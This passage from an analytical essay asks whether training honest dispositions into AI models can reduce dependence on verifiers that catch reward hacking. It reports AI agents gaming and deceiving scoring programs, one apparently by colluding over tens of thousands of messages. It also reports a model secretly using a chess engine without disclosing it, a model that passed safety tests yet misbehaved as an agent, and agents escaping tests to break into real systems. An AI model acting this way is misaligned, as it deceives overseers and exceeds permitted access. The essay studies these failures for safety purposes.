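Matched bettors also spread their methods through forums, but forum readers already want the money. In the laboratory, seeing an exploit seems to create a model's inclination to use it. Something similar may have happened outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's scoring program.

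### Whether good dispositions make good rules unnecessary

People often don't exploit loopholes. METR pays human testers more for better scores on the same tasks it gives to models, and knows of only one who cheated in the way that models do. A few started their clocks late, which is an easier way to cheat. The scoring still worked well enough for people because most of them weren't trying to exploit it. If developers could train a similar attitude into models, they wouldn't need perfect verifiers.

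*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) offers some support for this. In a test of "your ability to play chess" against a very strong program, OpenAI's Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself. After reading the definition, Astra played five more games without the engine and lost. A bonus hunter, by contrast, would keep collecting an offer after learning its true purpose. The result also shows the value of a clear rule, because the model's disposition was the same in both versions and only the wording changed.

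Making a model less disposed to cheat can greatly reduce the share of attempts a verifier has to stop. If a verifier stopped half of all attempts, then at Gray Swan's rates cheating would succeed in 0.4% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs and about 25% of Grok 4.7's. To bring Grok 4.7 down to 0.4%, the verifier would have to stop more than 99% of attempts.

This advantage is less secure while training continues, because training with imperfect rewards also shapes the model's disposition. In the earlier example, the exploit's odds quadrupled every round, so a model that started with odds a hundred times lower would reach the same point only three or four rounds later. Developers can reward honesty, but a person or another model has to judge what looks honest, and that judgement has loopholes too. MacDiarmid's model, for example, passed safety tests in conversation and then misbehaved as an agent.

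The case for relying on dispositions is therefore much stronger for a finished model than for one still in training. Even a finished model needs checks in proportion to the harm it could do, since testers can miss a bad disposition. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage such behaviour, and continued to expand its alignment training. It also added a test that gives the model a hacking exercise it cannot solve without going outside the permitted systems.
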